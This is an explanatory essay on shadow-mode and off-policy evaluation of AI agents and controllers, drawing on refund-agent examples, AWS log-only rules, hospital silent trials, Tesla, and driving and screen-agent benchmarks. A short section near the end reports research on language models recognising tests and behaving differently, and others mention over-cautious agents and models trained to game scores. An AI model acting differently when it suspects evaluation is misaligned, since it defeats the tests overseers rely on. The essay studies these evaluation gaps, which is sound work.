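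*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a "read-first" agent, which can search, compare and draft but cannot write to any system. A shadow agent needs at least this restriction. The paper also recommends giving every agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs. It cites a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Without a separate identity, the shadow agent's lookups would be mixed up with those of the live agent or the staff. The paper proposes a framework but reports no trial of it.

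A tool that writes data must appear to work without changing anything. If the shadow agent calls the refund tool, a stand-in has to reply that it paid the refund. But if the agent then checks the order before writing to the customer, the real database still lists the request as waiting for evidence, so the agent may conclude that the payment failed and try again. The log would then contain a double refund that the simulation caused. To avoid this, the simulator has to keep a private layer of changes over the real data and include them in every later lookup. Tether's disposable copy of the file system is similar, except that a shadow run would always discard the copy.

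No simulator can show how other people would have responded to the shadow agent. If the shadow agent asks a customer when her grinder broke, she never receives the question, and her next message instead answers the live agent's request for a photograph.

The simplest response is to restart the shadow agent at each step from the actual conversation. After the customer sends the photograph, for example, the shadow agent receives the conversation so far and chooses one next action. This gives a clean comparison at every step, but only in situations that the live agent created. If the two agents agree on 95% of steps and the steps are independent, they agree on all ten steps of a ten-step task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). In the other 40%, the shadow agent would have ended up in a situation that the log doesn't cover.

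The alternative is to let the shadow agent continue with a language model playing the customer. This produces complete runs, but their quality depends on how realistically the model behaves. A simulated customer who always answers politely and truthfully would make almost any support agent look good. It seems best to use the restarted steps to compare decisions and the simulated conversations mainly to find faults.

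### Running cost and copied data

The retailer pays for the candidate's answers but uses none of them. At three cents a request, 20,000 requests a month would cost $600. An agent that makes ten model calls per request could cost several times as much.

Reviewing disagreements can easily cost more than the computing. If the candidate disagrees on 8% of 20,000 monthly requests and each disagreement takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 80 hours a month.

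The retailer can save money by copying only one request in ten, but rare cases may then be missing from the log. If only 30 requests a month concern orders above 500 dollars, the log would include about three of them. The retailer could instead copy all of the rare cases and a tenth of the common ones, then correct for the different sampling rates when it calculates totals. It could also run the candidate on saved snapshots at night, when computing may be cheaper. This tests the candidate's choices but not whether it can respond in time during the day.

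A shadow run also creates a second copy of personal data. The snapshot contains the customer's message and purchase history, and if the candidate runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives them too. When a customer asks the retailer to delete her data, the retailer has to delete it from the shadow log as well.

Hospitals face stricter requirements. In the chest X-ray study, the researchers anonymised all the data to comply with NHS standards and European privacy law. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises keeping the model's output out of the medical record during a silent run. It adds that such studies in the United States typically need an ethics review, usually a faster one, and a formal decision on whether the software counts as a medical device.

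The retailer needs some identifier in the log to match a later dispute to a record, which makes it harder to anonymise the log. It could replace the customer's name with a random code, store the key elsewhere and delete it once the outcomes are in. The customer's message is harder to anonymise because it may mention her name or address, and removing the text would also remove what the candidate based its choice on.

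### Shadowing a rule

A shadow run can also test a new deterministic rule. A programmer can try the rule on invented cases, but needs real requests to find out how many customers it would affect.

AgentCore has a log-only setting for shadow runs. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the gate evaluates a log-only rule on every request, but only the active rules determine its decision.

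Suppose the retailer wants to lower its refund limit from 500 to 300 dollars. It keeps the old rule active and adds a log-only rule that forbids refunds above 300. A 400-dollar refund still goes through, and AgentCore counts a "decision flip" because the new rule would have stopped it. The 640-dollar television refund also matches the new rule, but it doesn't count as a flip because the gate already denies it. The number of flips is therefore the number of extra cases the retailer's staff would have to handle.

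The retailer has to write this change as a prohibition. A log-only rule *permitting* refunds up to 300 dollars would produce no flips, because the old rule already permits them.

According to AWS, a sustained count of zero means that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. A zero can be misleading when two new rules depend on each other, because AgentCore tests each log-only rule with the active rules but without the other log-only ones. Suppose one new rule permits store credit and another forbids store credit above 100 dollars. No active rule permits store credit yet, so the prohibition never changes a decision. It would start blocking credit above 100 dollars once the retailer activated the first rule. AgentCore can also fail to finish evaluating the log-only rules on some requests, and it counts these separately so that a team does not mistake missing results for zeros.

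AWS recommends the same mode for rules that depend on a classifier's score. A team might start with a rule that forbids messages scoring above 0.7 for violent content, collect scores for days or weeks, have people label a sample, and then choose the final threshold. AWS's instructions describe a score for every request, but its list of metrics includes scores only for requests that matched the rule. If the list is right, a team starting at 0.7 would get no scores for the additional messages that a threshold of 0.6 would catch, so it would be wise to start with a low threshold.

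The retailer can make either a single rule or the whole rule engine log-only, and this choice determines how much protection remains during the test. If only the new 300-dollar rule is log-only, it blocks nothing, but the 500-dollar limit and every other active rule still work. If the whole engine is log-only, the gate denies nothing, even under rules marked as active. The agent would pay 640 dollars for the television, and the log would record that the rules prohibited it. This setting is reasonable before the agent can reach real payments, but on a live agent it switches the gate off.

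Moving an existing rule to log-only has the same effect on decisions as deleting it. If the rule is a prohibition, the actions it blocked may now go ahead. If it is a permission, the gate starts denying the actions it allowed, because AgentCore denies any action that no active rule permits. For example, moving the retailer's 500-dollar permission to log-only just to observe it would stop every refund.

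### Silent trials in hospitals

Some of the most informative published shadow runs come from medicine, where researchers call them silent trials. They show that a model can do well on stored data and then fail completely on live data for a trivial reason.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys would need surgery in infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The researchers trained it on images from 294 patients. On a random fifth of that data, its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Here, AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery above a randomly chosen one that did not.

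From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients while the doctors, who could not see its predictions, treated them as usual. The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, the model flagged all 523 kidneys as needing surgery, including the 387 that did not.

The researchers first suspected that the low AUROC came from a change in the patients. The new patients were younger, 35 weeks old on average instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

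The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, which lose a little detail in compression, and the new ones were PNGs, which do not. Passing the new images through the same cropping and adjustment steps made no real difference, but when the researchers also saved the results as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. A log of only the predictions would have shown the failure but not its cause, which is a good reason to store the input exactly as the model received it.

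Kwong and colleagues found this repair by experimenting on the silent trial's data, so those scores could be too high. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.92 from the images alone and 0.91 with age and side added, which is much better evidence that the repair worked.

The repaired model was still far from precise, and its AUROC of 0.92 alone would give too favourable an impression. Using only images, it caught 99% of the kidneys that needed surgery but also flagged 48% of those that did not, and only about one in five flagged kidneys needed an operation. The researchers had prioritised catching nearly every case because they considered a missed one especially harmful.

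Live data can also confirm earlier test results. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted whether each of 1,052 admissions would be short or long, and its accuracy of 77.6% was consistent with the earlier results.

The patients in a shadow run sometimes differ from those in the stored test set. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a silent run on chest X-rays in May and June 2020, in which 10.1% of the live examinations preceded a serious deterioration, compared with 20.3% in the test set. The run also showed that the hospital could get a prediction in about two seconds without special processors.

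A fall like that makes alarms less trustworthy even if the model works as well as before. Suppose a model catches 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Half of its alarms would be right at the test set's rate, but fewer than a third would be right at the live rate. The retailer would face the same problem if it trained a fraud model on December's requests and ran it in March, when a smaller share of requests was fraudulent.

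A silent run can also measure how many alarms staff should expect, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends. But it cannot directly show that a tool would save time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, because nobody is using the tool yet.

Researchers report these trials inconsistently. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of silent trials in *Nature Health*, led by researchers at the university. The reviewers found huge variation in how hospitals ran the trials and what they measured. Some studies reported scores that were of no use to clinicians, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. No formal guidelines exist, but one of the reviewers, Melissa McCradden, leads a project to write some and wants silent trials to become mandatory. She also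 worked on the hydronephrosis study, so she was reviewing a method she has used and advocates.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), another review, also concludes that silent evaluation has no standard method. Only 18 studies of medical AI after development met its criteria, and these were mostly from wealthy countries and weighted towards radiology. Neither review shows how often a silent trial catches a serious fault. Teams that abandon a model after a bad trial have little reason to publish, so the true rate may be higher than the literature suggests.

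### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla has described by far the largest use of shadow mode, but the evidence for its results comes mostly from Tesla. In its cars, a human driver is usually in control. According to an early Teslarati report, new cars would log when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted and compare that with what the driver did. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the goal was to improve the software until it drove better than people. The statistics were meant to help convince regulators.

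Tesla later wrote, in a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars test its technology in this way. New features run in the background "without actuating vehicle controls", and Tesla compares them with its existing Autopilot and with its customers' driving. Tesla also wrote that it can draw on billions of miles of driving data.

The scale is an advantage because dangerous situations are rare and a small fleet might never encounter some of them. But nobody can tell from the total mileage how often the software disagreed with the driver, or which of them was right. Drivers also make mistakes, so software that agrees with them may still drive unsafely.

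Outsiders have examined Tesla's data for other reasons. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) relays a *Washington Post* report on a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla claimed it could not find the crash data, but a hacker working with the plaintiffs' lawyers found it within minutes on a copy of the car's Autopilot computer. InsideEVs' *Dutch Company Claims It Has Decoded Tesla's Driving Data* reports that the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, decoded the cars' stored driving logs and found more information than it had known existed.

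These investigations confirm that the cars keep detailed records, but they did not examine whether Tesla's shadow comparisons were accurate or what Tesla concluded from them. The lawsuit also shows why someone other than the operator should be able to read such a log.

The same data raises privacy questions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard*, Tesla's cars periodically upload one type of log when their owners connect them to Wi-Fi. Tesla appears to link this log to the individual car and store it permanently, though the company did not respond to requests for clarification.

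### Language models

The hospital models above each make a single prediction and don't call tools. Their results are good evidence that live data can expose faults that tests on stored data miss, but weaker evidence about agents that act over many steps, for which the simulation problems are much harder.

El Arab and colleagues include studies of language models but classify them as safety testing before deployment, not live monitoring. In one of those studies, a language model helped doctors read brain scans faster and more accurately on average, but also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones. A silent run could not have found that problem because it would have hidden the model's answers from the doctors.

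*FSPO* (2026) reports a measured shadow comparison for a controller that manages the computing budget when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers gave four decision methods the same 150 stored records from an outside source and logged what each recommended. They call this a shadow protocol, but it is closer to research mode because the records were stored.

Each method chose from three types of action. Random choice and a simple learning method each recommended all three at some point, a fixed rule recommended two, and the new controller recommended only one. These differences don't show which method behaves best. The log lists 70,003 tokens and 973.5 seconds of processor time for every method because those figures describe the original system's run, which the recommendations did not affect.

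## What a shadow run cannot show

A shadow log records what the candidate would have done, but it contains results only for the actions the rules took. Those results also apply to the candidate if it chose the same action. If it chose a different one, nobody knows how that choice would have turned out, and whether promoting the candidate would help depends on those cases.

### The range the log allows

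Suppose the retailer runs its trained model in shadow mode on 10,000 refund requests. The retailer counts a request as resolved if the customer got what she was owed without having to write again.

| | Requests | Resolved by the rules | Resolved by the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the same action | 9,400 | 8,460 (90%) | 8,460 (90%) |
| They chose differently | 600 | 420 (70%) | Unknown, from 0 to 600 |
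| Total | 10,000 | 8,880 (88.8%) | 8,460 to 9,060 (84.6% to 90.6%) |

The candidate could be anywhere from 4.2 points worse than the rules to 1.8 points better. It would beat them if it resolved more than 70% of the cases where the two disagree, but the log has no results for the candidate's choices in those cases.

Collecting more data does not narrow the range, because its width equals the share of requests on which the two disagree. A million requests in the same proportions would still give 84.6% to 90.6%. A candidate that disagreed on only 1% of requests would have a range one percentage point wide, but promoting it would also change very little.

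Sometimes the result of the rules' action shows how the other choice would have turned out. The customer with the cracked coffee grinder sent her photograph the next day, so an immediate refund would have been right. If 250 of the 600 disagreements ended with a photograph that confirmed the damage, and the candidate had wanted to refund all 250, the bottom of the range would rise from 84.6% to 87.1%. Refusals are much less informative, because honest and dishonest customers who give up after a refusal look the same in the log.

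### Reweighting the logged results

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well one policy would do from data gathered while another was acting. The standard tool is the inverse-propensity estimator, which Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, set out for ranked lists of products or videos. For single actions it is

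V = (1/n) Σ [p_new(a | x) / p_old(a | x)] × r

Here x is a request, a is the action the old policy took, and r is the result (1 if the request was resolved, 0 otherwise). The fraction compares how likely each policy was to take that action.

Suppose the old policy tossed a coin to choose between refunding and asking for evidence, while the new one always refunds. Each logged refund gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and each request for evidence gets a weight of zero. Refunds count double because they also represent similar customers who were asked for evidence. Averaged over many customers, the weighted outcomes give the right estimate for the new policy.

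Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's results from the old policy's logs, works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. This is the *support condition*. A deterministic controller gives one action a probability of 1 and all others 0, so when it is the old policy, the condition fails wherever the new policy would choose a different action.

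On the refund log, the weight is 1 for each of the 9,400 agreements and 0 for each of the 600 disagreements. The estimate is therefore 8,460/10,000, or 84.6%. This is the bottom of the range because the formula in effect counts every disagreement as a failure. Tanaka and colleagues prove the general result that the estimate falls short, on average, by exactly the value of the choices that the old policy could never have made.

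A common variant, the self-normalised estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests, which gives 8,460/9,400, or 90%. That figure would be correct if the candidate did as well on the disagreements as on the agreements. This seems unlikely, because the rules scored only 70% on the disagreements, which are probably the harder cases.

This is dangerous because both numbers look precise. The usual 95% interval is about 83.9% to 85.3% for the first and 89.4% to 90.6% for the second. The two intervals do not overlap, although they come from the same log. A team that calculated only one would see a narrow interval and might reject or promote the candidate based on it.

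Online advertising has the same problem. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that in an auction where the highest bidder always wins, the losing ads have no chance of appearing, so the standard estimators cannot predict how those ads would have performed.

Tanaka and colleagues found a way around the problem for ranked lists. Even if the software always shows the same list, users click on different items, so the researchers build the weights from the probability of a click instead of the probability of a ranking. The method assumes that what a user does after clicking on an item doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The refund desk can't use this method because it takes one action per request and the customer has no list to choose from.

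### Judging or predicting the missing results

The simplest remedy is to ask experienced staff whether the candidate's choice would have worked. If they judge that it would have resolved 84% of the 600 disagreements, adding those 504 successes to the 8,460 gives an estimate of 89.6%.

This assumes that a reviewer can tell from the record what would have happened. The retailer can partly check that by having the reviewers judge the rules' choices on the same requests, with the results hidden, and comparing their verdicts with the log. If they expected 78% to succeed and only 70% did, they are about eight points too generous. Subtracting eight points from the candidate's 84% would lower its total to 89.2%. The correction is rough, since reviewers may be generous about refusals and harsh about refunds, but it is better than using their verdicts uncorrected.

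Software can do some of this judging, but it has similar limits. *VeriCUA* (2026) tests automated judges that decide whether an agent operating a computer finished its task. Working from recordings, the best judge was right on 87.2% of runs in one collection but only 70.4% of a harder subset. The paper notes that a judge working from a recording can use only what the recording contains.

Another option is to train an *outcome model*, which predicts the result of a given action on a given request, and apply it to the candidate's choices. If it predicted that 85% of them would succeed, the total would be 89.7%. But every damage claim that the rules paid came with a photograph, so the training data doesn't show what happens when the retailer pays a claim without one. The model has to extrapolate from customers who sent photographs, and they may well be more honest than those who didn't.

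*Doubly robust* estimators combine an outcome model q with the weights, written here as w:

V = (1/n) Σ [q(x, new action) + w × (r − q(x, logged action))]

The second term corrects the model's prediction by its error on the logged action. With good support, the estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are correct, hence the name. On the refund log, w is zero for every disagreement, so the estimate is just the outcome model's uncorrected prediction in the cases where the retailer needs the correction.

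Fixed thresholds offer a little more information. The rules pay a 499-dollar refund at once and send a 501-dollar one to a person, so comparing otherwise similar requests just below and above the limit shows roughly what difference the action makes. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops an estimator for logs in which some actions never occur. The estimator relies on the assumption that the difference between two actions is the same for every kind of case, which the paper acknowledges may be implausible in some applications. For the retailer, the assumption would mean that sending a request to a person helps as much with a 20-dollar toaster as with a 500-dollar television.

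### Trying every action

For some tasks, the missing results can be collected by trying every action on the same input. Nunepalli (2026), in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for a system that fetches relevant passages before answering a question. For each question, the system could fetch two, five or ten passages and answer cautiously, fetch five and answer more freely, or refuse without fetching any. Nunepalli ran all five actions on every question and logged each one's accuracy, cost and errors. Any policy that picks among the five can then be scored by averaging the logged results of the actions it picks, without weights or a support condition.

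A test of just 200 questions was enough to expose a serious fault in one learned policy. When the scoring weighted cost heavily, the policy refused 94.5% of the questions and answered 1.5% correctly. A fixed rule of always fetching two passages and answering cautiously got 25% right and scored far better on the measure the policy was meant to improve.

Two hundred questions were not enough to show a small improvement. When the scoring favoured quality, a learned policy scored −0.029 against −0.042 for the best fixed action, and accuracy rose from 25% to 27.5%, a difference of five questions. But Nunepalli also reports a score of −0.024 for the same fixed action under the same scoring, from another comparison. The two scores for the fixed action differ by more than the learned policy's gain. Nunepalli gives no confidence intervals and warns against reading much into small differences.

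Replay of this kind needs a task where actions have no lasting effects and someone can score the result afterwards, such as answering questions from a fixed collection or writing code in a disposable copy of a project that has good tests. It doesn't work for refunds, because the retailer cannot pay a customer, see what she does, and then go back and ask her for a photograph instead.

### Carrying out a few of the candidate's choices

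What the retailer can do is carry out the candidate's choice on a random 10% of the disagreements, as long as the gate permits it. That gives about 60 real results. If the true success rate is 84%, the standard error is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 60) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points.

The support condition now holds, because each of the candidate's choices had a one-in-ten chance of being taken. If 50 of the 60 succeed, each counts ten times, and the inverse-propensity estimate is (8,460 + 10 × 50)/10,000, or 89.6%. An error of 4.7 points on 6% of requests changes the overall estimate by about 0.3 points, so the sixty trials narrow the six-point range to roughly 89.0% to 90.2%. Whether that margin justifies promotion depends on later statistical tests.

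Halving the standard error would take four times as many trials. The retailer could get them by waiting, or by trying the candidate's choice on 40% of disagreements.

However, this is no longer pure shadow mode. Sixty customers get a decision that the rules would not have made, and about ten of those decisions are wrong. If all ten were mistaken refunds of 180 dollars, the experiment would cost 1,800 dollars. It is a canary release covering 0.6% of requests, aimed at the informative ones.

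A controller's decisions can be randomised and still be reproducible. The software can derive each draw from the request number with a fixed formula and a stored secret, so an auditor who reruns the case gets the same decision. The log must also record the probability of each draw, since the weights depend on it.

The rate can also vary. The retailer might try 30% of disagreements on orders under 50 dollars and 2% on larger ones. A success at 2% has a weight of 50, so a single lucky refund would raise the estimate by half a point. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how best to spread the trials. In one example, a logging policy that randomised among only ten promising actions for each user was as accurate with 1,000 observations as one that randomised evenly over all actions was with 100,000. The saving depends on already knowing roughly which actions are promising.

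Some of the candidate's choices will stay untested. Suppose that in 50 of the 600 disagreements, the candidate would refuse a customer whom the retailer would pay under its own rules. If the retailer is unwilling to refuse those customers, half a percentage point of the candidate's score remains unknown.

### Situations the candidate would create

Even a result for every logged request would not show how the candidate would perform after promotion, because its decisions would change which requests arrive. If it often refunded damage claims without a photograph, some customers would notice and tell others, and people would start claiming refunds for grinders that they had broken themselves or that were not broken. The shadow log comes from a period when customers knew that the retailer asked for photographs. The 60 random trials would probably not reveal the change either, because too few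 customers would get an easy refund for anyone to notice a pattern.

When an agent acts in several steps, the problem arises within a single task. A shadow agent that restarts at every step is tested only in situations that the live agent created. Small differences also add up over a task. Even with 98% agreement per step, the two agents would agree at every step in only 67% of 20-step tasks.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. They studied policies that learn by copying an expert, and showed that the gap between copy and expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result in this form. Let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1, and let the policy depart from the expert's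 choice on a share ε of the situations that the expert meets. Then

policy's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

For 20 steps and 2% disagreement, the extra loss can be as high as 20² × 0.02 = 8. Multiplying the number of steps by the chance of a mistake gives only 20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

A simple case reaches the limit. The 2% is an average over all 20 steps, so the policy could disagree with the expert at the first step on 40% of tasks and agree everywhere else. If a wrong first step ruins the whole task, the expected cost is 0.4 × 20 = 8, yet a shadow log would show 98% agreement. The retailer should therefore break its agreement rate down by step, and worry more about disagreements at the start of a task than at the end.

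Mistakes do less damage when they are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues show that if any single departure adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the task, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 2, the bound is 0.8 instead of 8. But ε here is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, which a shadow run does not measure. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the policy act during training and has the expert mark what it should have done in the situations it reached.

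These bounds describe the worst case, but a candidate that departs from the rules may also do better than the rules. More recently, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives guarantees that do not get worse with task length for policies trained with logarithmic loss, which is also standard for language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that for continuous actions such as steering, the error can grow exponentially with task length, even when the expert is simple. The 2024 guarantees depend on how the policy was trained, so someone who has only an agreement rate from a shadow log has little reason to rely on them.

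A language model can get the first step of a task right and still fail later. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task requires no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Yet the best ordinary model tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

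Part of the reason was that the models got worse after their own mistakes. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the further accuracy fell at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this. A shadow agent that restarts from the live agent's record never has its own earlier mistakes in its context, so its error rate could be lower in shadow mode than when it acts alone.

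The effect may matter less now than when Sinha and colleagues measured it. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, and one, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn. But such a model can still leave the path the log covers by making a different reasonable choice.

### What driving tests miss

Driving researchers have measured how much this matters, because they can run the same model in both *open-loop* and *closed-loop* tests. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for each recorded scene, and its plan has no effect on the next scene. Shadow mode is an open-loop test on live data. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the model directs, then shows the model the view from the car's new position.

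Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published scores for methods tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The oldest open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, which resembles an agreement rate. Among seven methods, the one with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score, and the method with the best closed-loop score ranked fourth by distance. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 (a perfect predictor would give −1), though the seven pairs of figures they list give about −0.14. Either correlation is weak, but seven methods are too few to show that the two scores are unrelated.

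Earlier work had already cast doubt on this measure. Wang and colleagues note that the winner of the open-loop part of a 2023 planning contest drove poorly in closed loop. In another study, a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores of its day. It could score well by predicting that the car would carry on as before, since that is what human drivers do most of the time.

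Judging the plan by its likely consequences works much better. A newer test, NAVSIM, simulates each four-second plan while the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and scores collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Wang and colleagues found that NAVSIM scores for eight methods had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their closed-loop scores. This is encouraging for shadow runs that score each proposal's predicted result instead of counting agreements.

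SafeDrive was one exception. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and ranked third of eight on NAVSIM, but it ranked fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Over four seconds, driving slightly too slowly barely affects the score. Wang and colleagues suggest that over a whole route, the car may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time. An over-cautious refund agent could similarly look good in shadow mode if each extra question to a customer looked harmless in the log and the log never showed her giving up after the fourth.

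Eight methods is a small sample. The methods also differ in their sensors and training data, and a single method's closed-loop score can vary by about five points from run to run. The closed-loop test is a better guide to real driving, but it is still a simulation with artificial images and traffic.

Other work from 2026 mostly supports this. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that scores on tests like NAVSIM are close to human level but only weakly reflect closed-loop driving. *LaWanle* (2026) partly explains why. The second version of NAVSIM adds views prepared in advance from points near the human driver's path, but a model still never sees a view that its own plan produced. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) finds that one widely used driving model gets much closer to collisions in closed-loop driving than in its training data, so it most needs practice in situations that the data seldom contained.

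In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers train models to raise such a score. They built 42 pairs of plans that were alike except that one of each pair went the wrong way, by 8.8 metres on average. The two plans in each pair got almost identical NAVSIM scores, because the original score gives no weight to the direction of travel. In closed loop, some of the gains from training reversed when the simulator steered a simple model of a car towards the planned path instead of moving the car exactly along it. The equivalent for an office agent would be a candidate that beats its rival with a simulated refund tool but loses to it with the real one.

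### Agents that operate a screen

Agents that operate websites and phone apps are closer to the refund agent than cars are, and open-loop tests often underestimate them. The usual offline test compares each of the agent's actions with one recorded by a person and counts any difference as an error, even though there may be several right ways to find an order. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025), one agent's success rate rose from 12% to 36% when its developers tested it on live websites instead. *UItron* (2025) reports the same pattern on Chinese phone apps and attributes it to the agent's freedom to explore and recover from mistakes in live tests, whereas one wrong step in the offline test fails the whole task.

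*GUI-Libra* (2026) puts the two effects, drift and harmless differences, into one formula. For a task of H steps,

chance of success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

M is the share of steps on which the agent matches the recording, and η is the share on which it does something different but equally valid. C measures drift. It is the largest factor by which any situation is more common at some step of the agent's own runs than in the recordings. On a 20-step task with a 98% match, the agent succeeds at least 60% of the time if C is 1 and every mismatch is an error. If half the mismatches are valid alternatives, that minimum rises to 80%. If half are valid but C is 3, the minimum is 40%.

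The formula shows what a shadow run would need to estimate, but it often guarantees nothing. When each step of a task has its own screens, as in most software, any one screen makes up a much larger share of the recordings of its step than of all the recordings. C is then about 20 for a 20-step task, even if the agent never drifts, and the right-hand side is below zero. The proof also requires the recordings to include every situation the agent reaches, which is the support condition applied to situations instead of actions.

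Offline tests can still help rank agents. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes a 100-task test that accepts more than one correct action at many steps. Agents that did better on it also completed more tasks when they acted on their own, with a limit of 15 steps. The limit probably helps the two results agree, because it leaves agents less time to drift or recover. For the retailer, this suggests trusting a shadow run more for short tasks, and having reviewers mark every acceptable action, not just the one the live agent took.

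### When the model can tell it is a test

All of this assumes that the candidate would make the same choices if they took effect. A language model may choose differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of each of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7. Acting on the difference seems to be less common. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied by more than one percentage point. A shadow run should be harder to recognize than an artificial test because its requests are real. The simulated tools are more likely to reveal the test, for example if the refund tool always replies instantly and never fails.

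## Training a learned policy beside the existing controller

A shadow run tests one fixed version of the candidate, but the candidate can also keep learning while the rules handle the requests. How much it can improve depends largely on whether it ever gets results from its own choices. Some designs provide those results by letting the learned policy decide when to take control, which takes final authority away from the fixed code.

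### Learning from the controller's logs

The simplest approach is to train the candidate to predict what the rules did. With enough data, the retailer would get a copy of its own rules that costs more to run and is harder to test. A candidate trained on less data would copy the rules less accurately, and might refund a 510-dollar order because it resembles the 490-dollar ones. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) decided against training on the existing controller's actions because the learned controller would learn to imitate them and might perform worse.

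The candidate could instead learn from the logged results. *Offline reinforcement learning* does this by estimating a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s. The policy then favours actions with high values.

But if the logs have no results for the actions on which the candidate would differ from the rules, Q's estimates for those actions are only guesses. Suppose the rules' action resolves 70% of one kind of request, and three alternatives would each resolve 60%. If the model estimates the alternatives at 48%, 61% and 75%, it picks the third because 75% is higher than 70%, and does worse than the rules. The more untried actions the model compares, the more likely it is to overestimate at least one of them.

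*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) lists the usual remedies. Training can keep the candidate close to the logged policy, lower the value estimates for actions outside the log, or learn values only from actions in the log. All three tend to pull the candidate towards the controller. The candidate can still improve if the log contains different actions on similar requests, though fixed rules produce hardly any such variation. For example, if two support workers handled damage claims differently, the candidate could copy whichever approach worked better.

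### An agent that decides when to take over

Gassert and Althoff execute some of the agent's actions to get results that would otherwise be missing. In their "reinforcement learning in shadow mode", the existing controller and the learning agent each propose an action at every step, and the system executes one of them. They tested two rules for choosing between the proposed actions.

Under one rule, the agent outputs an extra number d, between 0 and 1, along with its action:

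execute the agent's action if d > η, otherwise the controller's

Here η is a threshold the designer sets. The agent learns both how to steer and when to ask for control from reward.

Under the other rule, a learned network estimates the value of both proposals:

execute the agent's action if Q(s, a_agent) > Q(s, a_controller), otherwise the controller's

The existing controller also acts alone for a random number of steps at the start of each training run. This gives the agent practice in promising situations, such as being close to the goal, that it would rarely reach by itself.

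The test was a small simulation. The agent starts at a random point in the left half of a 10-by-10 square and has to reach a random goal in the right half, moving at most one unit in each direction per step. In 95% of cases, the square contains a line-shaped obstacle. The existing controller heads straight for the goal, which is ideal when the path is clear, but it gets stuck when the obstacle is in the way. The agent earns 500 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for each step that doesn't reach it. This reward is called *sparse* because the agent gets no sign of progress until it arrives. A denser version adds points for getting closer and deducts points for collisions. Gassert and Althoff ran the training five times with different random seeds.

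Without the existing controller, the agent learned nothing from the sparse reward. With the dense reward, it moved towards the goal but failed to stop precisely on it. Combining the two under the dense reward, with the agent deciding when to act, worked much better than the existing controller alone, even though the controller supplied the action in over 90% of steps. In a case that Gassert and Althoff map in detail, the agent took over mainly behind the obstacle, and the controller resumed once the way was clear. The share of steps in which the learned policy acts is therefore a poor measure of how much it matters.

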